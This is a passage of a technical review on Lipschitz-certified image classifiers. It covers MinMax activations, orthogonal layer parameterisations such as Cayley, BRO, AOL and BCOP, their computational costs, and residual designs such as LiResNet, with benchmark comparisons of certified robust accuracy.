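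MinMax can represent |x| without this loss. A first layer produces the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting the pair gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a second layer with weights (1/√2, −1/√2) returns |x|. Both layers have norm 1. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it rearranges the entries of the gradient without changing its length. MinMax is the simplest case of GroupSort. Anil and colleagues proposed this activation, which divides the units into groups of any chosen size and sorts each group.

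### What sorting networks can approximate

Anil and colleagues also proved a universal approximation theorem for networks with MinMax activations. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely. When the distance between inputs is Euclidean, the theorem requires the longest row of the first weight matrix to have length 1 and every later matrix to have an ∞-norm (the largest row sum of absolute values) of 1. Most certified image classifiers constrain the spectral norm instead.

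The proof relies on the ∞-norm, which allows two networks in the class to run side by side inside a larger one that is also in the class. A final sort then returns the maximum and minimum of their outputs. The class also contains a function through any two points that a 1-Lipschitz function could pass through. By a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, these two properties are sufficient for universality. The construction fails with spectral norms because stacking two matrices of norm 1 can produce a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether networks with spectral-norm constraints are universal, though they had not found a function that such networks failed to approximate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves universality for a class of residual networks, again for functions with one output.

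One could approximate each of a classifier's scores separately, but a Lipschitz bound on each score is weaker than the same bound on the whole vector. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), which uses GroupSort networks to solve differential equations, notes that the Euclidean constant can then be larger by up to the square root of the number of outputs. The certified radius falls only by a factor of √2, regardless of the number of classes, because the difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores changes by at most twice the distance moved, compared with √2 times for two scores in a 1-Lipschitz vector.

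To see how much slope trained networks use, Anil and colleagues built a task with a known best answer. The network had to make its average score on one set of points exceed its average on another by as much as possible. They chose the points so that the best 1-Lipschitz function was a cone of slope 1, which achieves a difference of 1.

| Activation | 128 inputs, depth 3 | 128 inputs, depth 7 | 512 inputs, depth 3 | 512 inputs, depth 7 |
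|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Maxout (largest value in each group) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| MinMax | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sorting the whole layer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 512 inputs, adding four layers improved the ReLU network by 0.03 and the MinMax network by 0.16, so depth helped much more when the activation preserved the gradient. Sorting the whole layer worked best here, but Anil and colleagues found it often harder to train, and in theory MinMax can represent every function that full sorting can.

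A similar experiment separated the effect of the activation from that of the weight matrices. The two sets of points were real images and images from a generative model, and a higher score again meant better use of the permitted slope. On CIFAR-10, a ReLU network scored 1.12 with only the largest singular value of each weight matrix capped, and 1.39 with orthogonal matrices. A MinMax network scored 1.62 with the cap and 2.08 with orthogonal matrices. The cap allows all singular values to equal 1, but in practice they rarely do.

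On MNIST, Anil and colleagues trained classifiers under a Lipschitz bound of 10. The ReLU network had an observed Lipschitz constant of about 8, while the GroupSort network came much closer to 10. Under tighter bounds, more ReLU units stayed active for most images, and in the worst case about 10% were always active and so added no nonlinearity. The theorem predicts this trade-off between slope and nonlinear processing.

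Leino and colleagues also found much higher certified robust accuracy with MinMax than with ReLU. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, their MinMax network reached 58.4% and their best ReLU network 51.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 22.4% and 15.6%. Some training settings differed, so the activation may not account for the whole gain. Hu and colleagues report that MinMax has since replaced ReLU throughout work on Lipschitz-certified networks.

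### Does looseness explain the failure of depth?

Hu and colleagues hypothesise that stacking LiResNet blocks gives diminishing returns because loose layer bounds compound. In a very deep network, they suggest, training has to hold down a computed bound much higher than the true Lipschitz constant, which over-regularises the network and destroys the capacity that the extra blocks should have added.

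Calculating the true Lipschitz constant takes too much computation, but one can search for a steep slope in the network and compare it with the computed bound. Leino and colleagues did this for their GloRo networks. They took 100 pairs of test images and adjusted each pair by gradient ascent for 7,500 steps to maximize the slope of the difference between two scores. The steepest slope they found is a lower bound on the true constant.

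| Dataset | Layers | Computed upper bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio | Excess per layer, if equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 | 5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the ratios and the number of layers. An excess of 10% per layer is plausible for a trained network, although the real figures may be lower. Leino and colleagues warn that the search becomes harder as images get larger, so missed steeper points may explain some of the gap on Tiny-ImageNet. Training against the bound tightens it. An MNIST network trained without it had a computed bound of 54,000, but the same search found a slope of only 140.

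Leino and colleagues also estimated that replacing the upper bound with the steepest slope they found would have raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58% to 64%. The true constant could lie anywhere between that slope and the upper bound, so the 64% isn't a valid certificate, but it suggests that the loose bound lowered certified accuracy by at most about six points for the network as trained. A network trained under a tighter bound might gain more.

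These measurements can't show how looseness grows with depth, because the networks had nearly the same number of layers. They do make one simple version of the hypothesis unlikely, in which every layer adds the same excess. At 5% per layer, going from 12 layers to 36 would divide every radius by about three, but LiResNet became slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 when its depth tripled. Its residual blocks differ from the plain layers in the table, but training probably also finds weights that keep the bound tight. It could do this by leaving the extra blocks close to the identity, where they add little looseness and little capacity. This would fit the hypothesis, but a network that was hard to optimise or had too few training images could also gain little from depth.

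A tight bound also doesn't guarantee high capacity. A single linear layer has an exact bound but can represent only linear functions. On MNIST, the slope found in Leino and colleagues' ReLU network was 94% of its computed bound, compared with 83% for the MinMax network. Yet the ReLU network certified 51.9% of test images at a radius of 1.58, while the MinMax network certified 62.8%. The ReLU network's bound may have been tighter because the network was closer to linear, as Anil and colleagues' theorem would suggest.

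A direct test would train the same architecture at several depths and report the computed bound, the steepest slope found and the certified accuracy on training images. If the hypothesis is right, either the ratio of the bound to that slope should grow with depth, or the extra blocks should change the signal less and less. A stronger test would use a small network and keep the weights, loss and data the same, but replace the product of layer bounds with a bound on several layers together, which takes more computation. If looseness is the cause, the fit to the training images should improve, and it should improve more in deeper networks. Switching to orthogonal layers is less conclusive because it also changes the optimisation.

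### Normalisation and attention

The need for small layer constants rules out some standard components, such as batch normalisation, which divides each channel by a standard deviation recorded during training and multiplies it by a learned scale. After training, this is a fixed linear map whose Lipschitz constant is finite but can be large. For example, a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1 stretches distances tenfold. Ordinary training depends on this rescaling to keep signals at a useful size, but in a certified network the Lipschitz bound is a product of layer constants that must include it.

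Group normalisation is worse because it divides by a standard deviation computed from the current image. When a group of channels is nearly uniform, that standard deviation is close to zero, and only a small constant added for numerical stability keeps the divisor above zero. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) gives this constant as about 10⁻⁶. Because the constant is under a square root, the layer can magnify small differences up to 1,000 times. *LipShiFT* replaces group normalisation with a layer that subtracts the mean without dividing, which can't lengthen a vector before any learned scaling. It also replaces GeLU, the usual activation in transformers, with MinMax. GeLU's Lipschitz constant is about 1.12, so twelve such activations would multiply the bound by 3.9.

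Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant. It represents an image as a sequence of vectors, one for each patch, and replaces each vector with a weighted average of the sequence. The weights depend on inner products between the vectors. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that the slope of this operation has no upper limit in any of the usual norms.

A sequence of N numbers is enough to see why. Suppose the weight of number j in output i is proportional to exp(a·xᵢ·xⱼ) for a fixed a. When xᵢ is zero, all the weights are equal, and output i changes with xᵢ at a rate of a·Var(x) + 1/N, where Var(x) is the variance of the sequence. Spreading the other numbers further apart can make the variance, and so the rate, arbitrarily large.

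Pixel values are bounded, so an image classifier with attention could still have a finite Lipschitz constant on real images. But the known bounds grow with sequence length and input size, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026). A version of attention based on distances between vectors does have a global constant, but only if two of its weight matrices are equal, and *LipsFormer* (2023) notes that this requirement lowers performance. *LipsFormer* instead uses cosine similarity and divides each residual branch by the number of blocks. The bound for the whole network is then at most e^κ, where κ is the largest constant of any branch. This stops the bound from growing with depth, but κ = 10 would still allow a constant of about 22,000. Menon and colleagues note that *LipsFormer* did not report robust accuracy.

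Menon and colleagues' network, LipShiFT, avoids attention by shifting some channels to neighbouring positions, which mixes information across the image without increasing the distance between any two inputs. With 49 million parameters and extra training images from a diffusion model, it reached a reported certified robust accuracy of 65.2% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Without the generated images, it reached 63.2%. In their comparison, CertViT, an earlier certified transformer that kept a form of attention, reached 33.1%, and the best residual network reached 78.1%. LipShiFT's accuracy rose with size from 21 to 195 million parameters, though the two largest networks had not converged after 800 epochs.

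The LipShiFT figures may be too high because Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound by one minus the dropout rate when they certify. Dropout switches off random units during training, but in PyTorch, which they used, it leaves the network unchanged at test time, so the smaller bound has no apparent justification. In their experiments, the highest dropout rate gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this adjustment. Accuracy under attack was 66.5% for the CIFAR-10 network trained with generated images, only 1.3 points above its certified accuracy. The attacks therefore don't contradict the certificates, but a bound that was too small would also narrow that gap.

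## How orthogonal layers are built and what they cost

The product bound stays tight for any number of stacked orthogonal layers, because the product of orthogonal layers is orthogonal and the MinMax activations between them only reorder values. A network of square orthogonal layers and MinMax activations therefore has a slope of exactly 1 in every direction at almost every input.

Classifiers also have to change width, which weakens the guarantee. A matrix with more rows than columns preserves every length if its columns are perpendicular unit vectors. A matrix with fewer rows than columns has to send some directions to zero, although it is still 1-Lipschitz if its rows are perpendicular unit vectors. Widening and then narrowing can make the product bound loose again. For example, if one layer turns a number x into the pair (x, 0) and the next keeps only the second entry, both layers have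 norm 1 but the output is always zero.

### What orthogonality gives up

The matrix WᵀW is symmetric, so for an n-by-n matrix W, the equation WᵀW = I imposes n(n + 1)/2 separate conditions on n² entries. That leaves n(n − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, a little under half the number of entries. A 512-by-512 orthogonal matrix has 262,144 entries but only 130,816 degrees of freedom, so a parameter count can overstate an orthogonal network's flexibility by a factor of about two.

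A square orthogonal layer also can't discard information. To recognise a dog, a classifier has to ignore the background, the lighting and most other differences between photographs of dogs. An ordinary layer can shrink the directions that carry this variation, but an orthogonal layer preserves length in every direction. The network therefore loses information only where it narrows or where an activation maps different inputs to the same output, as MinMax does with (1, 2) and (2, 1).

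Extra width makes shrinking possible again. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal and turns (x, 0) into (0.6x, 0.8x). If a later layer drops the second entry, 0.6x remains. The same construction works for any square matrix of spectral norm at most 1, using an orthogonal matrix with twice as many rows and columns.

### From free parameters to an orthogonal matrix

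An ordinary gradient step would make an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal, so most methods train an unconstrained matrix V, compute an orthogonal matrix W from it at every step, and backpropagate through that computation. In the table, A = V − Vᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The n(n − 1)/2 entries above its diagonal determine the rest, and an n × n orthogonal matrix has the same number of degrees of freedom.

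| Map | Formula for W | Main work in each training step |
|---|---|---|
| Björck iteration | repeat V ← 1.5V − 0.5VVᵀV | two matrix products per round |
| Polar factor (LOT) | V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) | several matrix products per round |
| Cayley transform | (I − A)(I + A)^(−1) | one n-by-n inversion |
| Exponential | I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + … | one matrix product per term |
| Block reflector (BRO) | I − 2V(VᵀV)^(−1)Vᵀ, where V has r < n columns | one r-by-r inversion and two products |

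For a dense layer, the computation needed to build the weight matrix W grows as n³ for most of these maps, whereas applying the layer to one image takes n² multiplications. Training builds W once per step, regardless of batch size. After training, one can store W and use it like any other matrix.

The 2-by-2 case has one degree of freedom, an angle, and every orthogonal matrix is either a rotation or a reflection. To apply the Cayley transform, let A have rows (0, −½) and (½, 0). Then I − A has rows (1, ½) and (−½, 1), while I + A has rows (1, −½) and (½, 1). The inverse of I + A has rows (0.8, 0.4) and (−0.4, 0.8). Multiplying I − A by this inverse gives

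W with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

Both rows have length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and their inner product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. W is a rotation by 53 degrees. With t in place of ½, the angle is 2·arctan(t), which approaches but never reaches 180 degrees as t grows. For the same reason, the Cayley transform can't produce a larger matrix with eigenvalue −1. The exponential of the same A is a rotation by half a radian, or 29 degrees, and larger entries in A can produce any angle. Both maps give the identity when A is zero, and neither can produce a reflection.

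The polar factor is computed directly from V. Let V have rows (2, 3) and (−1, 1). This matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 3.62 and the perpendicular direction by 1.38. These two factors are its singular values. Replacing both with 1 and keeping the singular vectors unchanged gives the polar factor, which is the same 53-degree rotation as before.

Björck iteration approaches the polar factor gradually. Once V is scaled so that no singular value exceeds 1, each round replaces every singular value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four rounds, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999. Earlier work had used 25 rounds, but Boissin, Mamalet, Fel and colleagues (2025) found 12 sufficient in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*. A singular value that starts at 0.01 is still only 0.89 after 12 rounds. This leaves some of the permitted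 slope unused, but the certificate still holds because the value doesn't exceed 1.

LOT, short for layer-wise orthogonal training, computes the polar factor with Newton's method for the inverse square root. In exact arithmetic, each round changes the singular values exactly as a Björck round does, but in practice LOT can be unstable. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, started LOT from ordinary random weights instead of the identity and got matrices that were far from orthogonal, even with 50 rounds instead of the recommended ten. Their measure, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, doesn't show whether any singular value rose above 1, which would invalidate the certificate.

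Lai and colleagues propose the block reflector as an alternative that needs no iteration. The matrix P = V(VᵀV)^(−1)Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V, and projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P. The layer W = I − 2P reverses the part of a vector inside that space and leaves the rest unchanged. Since W is symmetric and W² = I − 4P + 4P = I, it is orthogonal. With the single column V = (1, −2), W is the reflection with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

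If V has a quarter as many columns as rows, the matrix to invert has a quarter of the side length, and inverting it takes about 1/64 of the work. However, a block reflector can't represent every orthogonal matrix. Choosing an r-dimensional space within n dimensions takes r(n − r) numbers, which is at most n²/4 (at r = n/2), about half as many as a general orthogonal matrix needs. Stacking layers can make up for this, because two reflections in a row make a rotation. For example, following the reflection above with one that flips the sign of the second entry gives the 53-degree rotation again.

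Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) keep every singular value at or below 1 without requiring exact orthogonality. Let mᵢⱼ be the entries of VᵀV. AOL multiplies column i of V by dᵢ = 1/√(Σⱼ|mᵢⱼ|). For an input x, the squared length of the output is the sum of mᵢⱼdᵢdⱼxᵢxⱼ over all i and j. Since |2dᵢxᵢdⱼxⱼ| ≤ dᵢ²xᵢ² + dⱼ²xⱼ², this sum is at most Σᵢ(dᵢ²xᵢ² Σⱼ|mᵢⱼ|) = Σᵢxᵢ², the squared length of x.

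AOL computes VᵀV with one matrix product, without inversion or iteration. For V with rows (2, 3) and (−1, 1), the singular values after AOL's rescaling are 1 and 0.41, so the layer still shrinks one direction by more than half. If the columns of V are already perpendicular, AOL rescales them to length 1 and the result is exactly orthogonal.

### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution applies the same small kernel of weights at every position in an image. It is linear, so a matrix can represent it, but for 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid that matrix has 65,536 rows and columns, even though a 3-by-3 kernel contains only 36,864 weights. Applying one of the maps above to the whole matrix would take far too long, and the result would generally need a kernel as large as the image.

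Orthogonalising a convolution's kernel isn't enough to make the layer orthogonal, because neighbouring patches overlap. For example, a one-dimensional layer with a single channel and a two-pixel kernel (a, b) has outputs a·xᵢ + b·xᵢ₊₁. If a = b = 1/√2, the kernel has length 1, but the layer makes a constant signal √2 times larger. The layer preserves every signal's length only if a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0, so one weight must be zero. It can then only copy the signal or shift it by a pixel, perhaps with the sign reversed. An orthogonal convolution with a small kernel can combine neighbouring pixels only if it has several channels.

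Block convolution orthogonal parameterisation (BCOP) shifts some channel directions and leaves others in place. It builds a k-by-k kernel for c channels as follows:

1. Use Björck iteration to make a matrix M with c/2 perpendicular columns of length 1. N = MMᵀ then projects a pixel's channel vector onto half of the channel space, and I − N projects it onto the other half.
2. Form the two-pixel kernel yᵢ = N·xᵢ + (I − N)·xᵢ₊₁. It preserves length because the two parts of each output are perpendicular, and every part of the input appears exactly once.
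3. Compose k − 1 horizontal kernels of this kind, k − 1 vertical ones and one orthogonal c-by-c matrix that mixes the channels. Multiply them out into a single k-by-k kernel.

A 3-by-3 kernel takes five such matrices. Once built, it runs as an ordinary convolution. But BCOP doesn't cover every orthogonal convolution. Boissin and colleagues discuss a known 2-by-2 example that BCOP can represent only with a 3-by-3 kernel, and they say that finding a complete parameterisation with a fixed kernel size is an open problem.

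BCOP's parameter space is also disconnected. Each block shifts a whole number of channel directions, and gradual changes to the weights can't alter that number. So gradient descent can get stuck in a region that doesn't contain the best kernel. Adding channels helps. Boissin and colleagues note that one connected region of BCOP with c channels can represent all orthogonal convolutions with c/2 channels.

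Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) makes BCOP faster and more flexible, but not more expressive. It adds direct support for strides, where the kernel moves several pixels at a time. Most earlier methods imitated a stride of 2 by packing each 2-by-2 patch into four times as many channels. Because the work of constructing the layer grows as the cube of the channel count, this multiplies it by 64. AOC instead follows a BCOP kernel with a second kernel whose size equals its stride. The second kernel's patches don't overlap, so orthogonalising the flattened kernel is enough.

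### Series and Fourier transforms

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) builds an orthogonal layer by taking the exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution L. To get L, SOC subtracts a kernel's transpose (channels swapped, pixels reversed) from the kernel. The layer's output is x + Lx + L²x/2! + L³x/3! and so on. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) describes an implementation that scales L to norm 1 and uses five terms in training and twelve at test time. Every power of L takes another convolution, so SOC stays slow after training.

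Lai and colleagues warn that the truncated series may break the 1-Lipschitz bound. The error should be small if L has norm at most 1. A sum that ends at L⁵ can then lengthen a vector by about 0.1%, and with twelve terms the error is a few parts in a billion. The scaling also prevents one SOC layer from turning any vector by more than one radian, or 57 degrees, so the layer stays fairly close to the identity.

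Cayley, LOT and BRO convolutions use the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution acts on each wave separately, multiplying its c channel values by a c-by-c matrix. The layer transforms the image and the kernel, makes each wave's matrix orthogonal (strictly, unitary, since its entries are complex), multiplies, and transforms back. Every step preserves length. LOT and BRO add a border of zeros so that opposite edges of the image don't mix. Cropping the border afterwards can reduce the length slightly but can't increase it.

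This replaces one enormous matrix with many small ones, one for each frequency. A 32-by-32 grid has 1,024 frequencies. With 256 channels, their matrices contain 67 million complex numbers and take up 537 megabytes, while a 3-by-3 kernel has about 590,000 real weights. Multiplying two complex numbers usually takes four real multiplications. For real images, about half the frequencies are redundant, and Lai and colleagues use this in BRO to halve the work and memory compared with LOT. Training also stores intermediate results for every matrix, so an iterative method such as LOT needs the most memory.

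Boissin and colleagues measured the cost on ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, with 224-by-224 images in batches of 128. The figures are multiples of the cost of ordinary convolutions:

| Layer | Training time | Training memory | Test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOC | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| BCOP | 2.85 | 1.84 | 1.25 |
| Cayley | 4.27 | 4.07 | 4.94 |
| SOC | 4.86 | 2.73 | 8.55 |

With batches of 512, training took 1.13 times as long as normal for AOC and 2.03 times for BCOP, because the time needed to build the kernel doesn't depend on the number of images. The comparison uses the original BCOP code, so the gap between AOC and BCOP comes from better programming, not a different family of kernels.

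Some of the other overheads in the table may also fall. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a software library of the same name, describes a version of SOC that multiplies the series out into one kernel per training step. With a tighter normalisation, it needs three or four terms instead of six. The paper also reports that tests found a published activation function, the Householder activation, to be √2-Lipschitz instead of 1-Lipschitz. If this is right, a network with several of these activations would need a correspondingly larger bound.

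### Seven layers with equal training time

Published results for different layers are hard to compare because the networks differ in size and training time. Prach and colleagues therefore put seven kinds of layer, including the residual layers CPL and SLL, into the same convolutional architecture and trained each with the same loss for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU. They tried four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and chose the learning rate and weight decay for each setting from 16 random trials.

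The table gives the certified robust accuracy at 36/255 after 24 hours, for the best size of each:

| Layer | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 |
| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 |

The second-largest size usually did best. The largest networks completed fewer epochs in the available time, and the largest LOT network didn't fit in 80 gigabytes of memory. SOC and LOT still came near the top despite being among the slower layers, while AOL needed little compute but trailed on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, a ten-class dataset with larger images, CPL led with 82.4%, BCOP reached 80.1% and SOC fell behind with 78.4%.

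AOL matched BCOP on CIFAR-10 and beat it on Tiny-ImageNet, so exact orthogonality did not decide the ranking either. Prach and colleagues suggest that starting near the identity matters more. SOC, CPL and SLL all add something to a copy of their input, and AOL and LOT start training at the identity, while BCOP and Cayley do neither. MinMax reduces the variance of the signal when it alternates with layers far from the identity, which may explain why BCOP and Cayley did worst on CIFAR-10.

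SLL fits this explanation poorly, as it ranked below LOT on all three datasets in the table and below AOL on two. The networks being compared also differ in both layer and starting point. The Cayley transform could help separate these two effects, because it gives the identity exactly when A is zero. If the explanation is right, a Cayley network that starts at the identity should match LOT.

### Seven layers in one pipeline with generated data

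Lai and colleagues swapped the convolutional layers of LiResNet and kept the rest of the pipeline the same, including their own loss and four million generated images for CIFAR-10. Memory limits forced them to use fewer layers for some methods. Certified robust accuracy was as follows:

| Layer | Convolutional layers | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10, 36/255 (%) | CIFAR-10, 108/255 (%) | CIFAR-100, 36/255 (%) |
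|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 2 | 59 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68 | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 |
| SLL | 12 | 83 | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 |
| Lipschitz-regularised | 12 | 83 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 |
| SOC | 12 | 83 | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 |
| BRO | 12 | 68 | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 |

The gap between LOT and BRO at 36/255 is 1.9 points, or 190 of the 10,000 test images. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the three best layers are practically tied. One of them, the Lipschitz-regularised layer, isn't orthogonal. The generated images raised the certified robust accuracy of BRONet, Lai and colleagues' own network, from 70.6% to 78.3%, a gain about four times the spread between layers.

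Depth may also explain some or all of the 1.9-point spread, since LOT had two convolutional layers and BRO had twelve. All seven networks used the same dense layers after the convolutions, and these may account for much of the fit. The choice of orthogonalisation therefore looks like a minor source of capacity in this pipeline. It mainly affects how many layers the available memory and time allow.

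A less suitable layer can still lower accuracy. Boissin and colleagues put AOC layers into a LiResNet training recipe with generated data and reached 75.0% on CIFAR-10 with 46 million parameters, compared with 78.1% for the original layers with 49 million. Without generated data, they reached 64.3%, compared with 58.2% for the original BCOP network. But their network had 16 times as many parameters and was trained differently, so the improvement isn't evidence that the layer is better.

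The ranking also depends on the architecture. Lai and colleagues ran another comparison on LipConvNet, a plain network of orthogonal convolutions, with ten layers for every method and no generated data. On CIFAR-100 at the largest width, BRO certified 36.7%, LOT 36.1% and SOC 35.5%. SOC was the worst of the three here, although it was the best layer on that dataset in Prach and colleagues' comparison. Compared with BRO, LOT took 4.7 times as long to train, and SOC took almost eight times as long at test time.

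### Whether more freedom per layer helps

With the block reflector, each layer's freedom can be varied without changing the method. Lai and colleagues did this on CIFAR-100, using a BRONet with six convolutional and four dense layers at two widths. The freedom column shows r(n − r) relative to its maximum.

| Columns in V | Relative freedom | Clean, width 256 (%) | Certified, width 256 (%) | Clean, width 512 (%) | Certified, width 512 (%) |
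|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n/8 | 0.44 | 51.6 | 39.2 | 52.8 | 40.2 |
| n/4 | 0.75 | 52.8 | 39.5 | 54.0 | 40.2 |
| n/2 | 1.00 | 53.4 | 39.0 | 54.1 | 39.7 |
| 3n/4 | 0.75 | 52.7 | 39.5 | 53.5 | 39.8 |

Clean accuracy was higher when the layers had more freedom, but certified robust accuracy at 36/255 did not follow this pattern and was lowest where the layers had the most freedom. The differences are small and were measured on test images, so they could reflect generalisation rather than fit. Lai and colleagues chose n/8 for Tiny-ImageNet to reduce overfitting. Still, the results give no sign that the missing degrees of freedom lower certified accuracy.

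LipConvNet also tests the idea that loose bounds make depth useless. Its five basic layers shrink the image, and any extra layers are square orthogonal convolutions followed by MinMax, which add no looseness to the bound. With BRO layers at the largest width, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 36.2% with 5 layers, 36.7% with 10, 36.6% with 15 and 36.5% with 20. Doubling the width of the ten-layer network from 32 to 64 initial channels raised certified accuracy from 35.4% to 36.7%. Looseness that compounds from layer to layer can't explain why the added depth helped so little. Difficult optimisation or too little training data could, but the results don't include accuracy on the training images, which would help to distinguish between them.

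## Residual layers that keep a Lipschitz bound

Very deep image classifiers became practical when researchers added shortcuts around their layers. A residual layer computes x + g(x), where the branch g usually consists of two or three convolutions with activations between them. If g starts near zero, the layer starts near the identity, and signals and gradients can pass through the whole network from the first training step. Hu and colleagues note in *Unlocking* that several earlier papers had found lower certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with residual networks than with plain convolutional ones, although residual layers seem like a natural remedy for certified networks that gain little from depth.

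### What the shortcut does to the bound

Suppose the branch g has Lipschitz constant k. If two inputs lie a distance δ apart, the shortcut keeps them δ apart and the branch outputs differ by at most kδ. By the triangle inequality, the sums differ by at most (1 + k)δ, so the general bound for the layer is 1 + k. With k = 1, the bound doubles at every block and reaches 4,096 after 12 blocks. A margin of 10 then certifies a radius of only 0.0017.

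A block reaches this bound only if the change in the branch output points in the same direction as the change in the input. Hu and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because random vectors in high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If the two changes are perpendicular and equally long, the block multiplies the distance by √2, and 12 such blocks multiply it by 64. The certified radii would then be 64 times too small. Trained branches aren't random, so the actual factor could be smaller or larger.

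### Averaging the shortcut and the branch

One way to keep the bound at 1 is to take a weighted average instead of a sum. Su, Byeon and Huang (2021), in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, use the block

f(x) = α·f₁(x) + (1 − α)·f₂(x),

where f₁ is the branch, f₂ is the shortcut and α is a learned number between 0 and 1. If f₁ and f₂ are both L-Lipschitz, then for two inputs a distance δ apart the outputs differ by at most αLδ + (1 − α)Lδ = Lδ, so f is L-Lipschitz too.

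Averaging weakens the signal. With α = ½, an identity shortcut and a branch whose changes are perpendicular to the input's, each block shrinks distances to 0.71 of their length, and 12 blocks shrink them to 1/64, the same factor of 64 as before. Dividing x + g(x) by its bound 1 + k gives exactly such an average, with α = k/(1 + k). Averaging therefore doesn't tighten the bound, and the factor that made the certificate loose now shrinks the signal instead.

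A smaller α shrinks the signal less but gives the branch less influence. In the perpendicular case, 12 blocks with α = 1/12 keep 37% of the distance, and so do 36 blocks with α = 1/36. Keeping that percentage as blocks are added therefore means dividing the same total branch weight among more blocks. With an identity shortcut and α strictly between 0 and 1, the average preserves every distance only if the branch just adds a constant to its input.

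Su and colleagues also describe a shortcut based on concatenation, which splits the channels into two groups, sends each through its own function and shuffles the results. The squared lengths of the two parts sum to the squared length of the whole, so the block is L-Lipschitz if both functions are, and it loses no signal if both preserve length.

In training, however, averaging did far better. Su and colleagues compared the options in a 22-layer network of orthogonal convolutions on CIFAR-10. Without shortcuts, its clean accuracy was 69.6% and its accuracy under attack at 36/255 was 59.2%. Concatenation raised these to 75.2% and 66.0%, and averaging raised them to 87.8% and 76.5%. At a smaller width, accuracy under attack also rose with depth, from 72.2% with 10 layers to 74.3% with 22 and 75.1% with 34.

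Orthogonal layers already preserve the length of the gradient, so the shortcuts must have helped by some means other than preventing vanishing gradients. But these experiments don't show that averaging raises certified accuracy. Su and colleagues normalised the images first, which raises the network's Lipschitz bound, and they report certificates only for a shallow plain network. That network's certified accuracy was 58.7%, nine points below its accuracy under attack.

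### Making the branch linear

Hu and colleagues' LiResNet avoids the general bound by removing the activation from the branch. Its block computes x + Wx, where W is a convolution, and then applies MinMax. Since x + Wx = (I + W)x, the block before the activation is a single linear layer with Lipschitz constant ‖I + W‖. Its kernel is the kernel of W with 1 added to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration on this kernel gives the constant directly.

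For example, let W have rows (0, −0.1) and (0.1, 0), so that it rotates a vector by 90 degrees and shrinks it to a tenth of its length. For the residual block x + Wx, the general Lipschitz bound is 1 + ‖W‖ = 1.1, but the exact constant is ‖I + W‖ = √1.01 ≈ 1.005. Multiplied over 12 such blocks, these give bounds of 3.14 and 1.06.

The actual block multiplies the convolution by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, and by a learned factor for each channel. Both scalings keep the branch linear. Hu and colleagues borrowed them from earlier work on residual networks that, like theirs, have no normalisation layers.

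A block with a linear branch cannot add a nonlinear correction to an otherwise unchanged signal. In an ordinary residual network, x can bypass every activation through the shortcuts, whereas in LiResNet the whole signal passes through MinMax after each block. This loses less information than ReLU would, since MinMax only reorders numbers. MinMax also leaves pairs that are already in order unchanged, so a block with W = 0 that follows another block has no effect. A deeper LiResNet can therefore reproduce a shallower one exactly.

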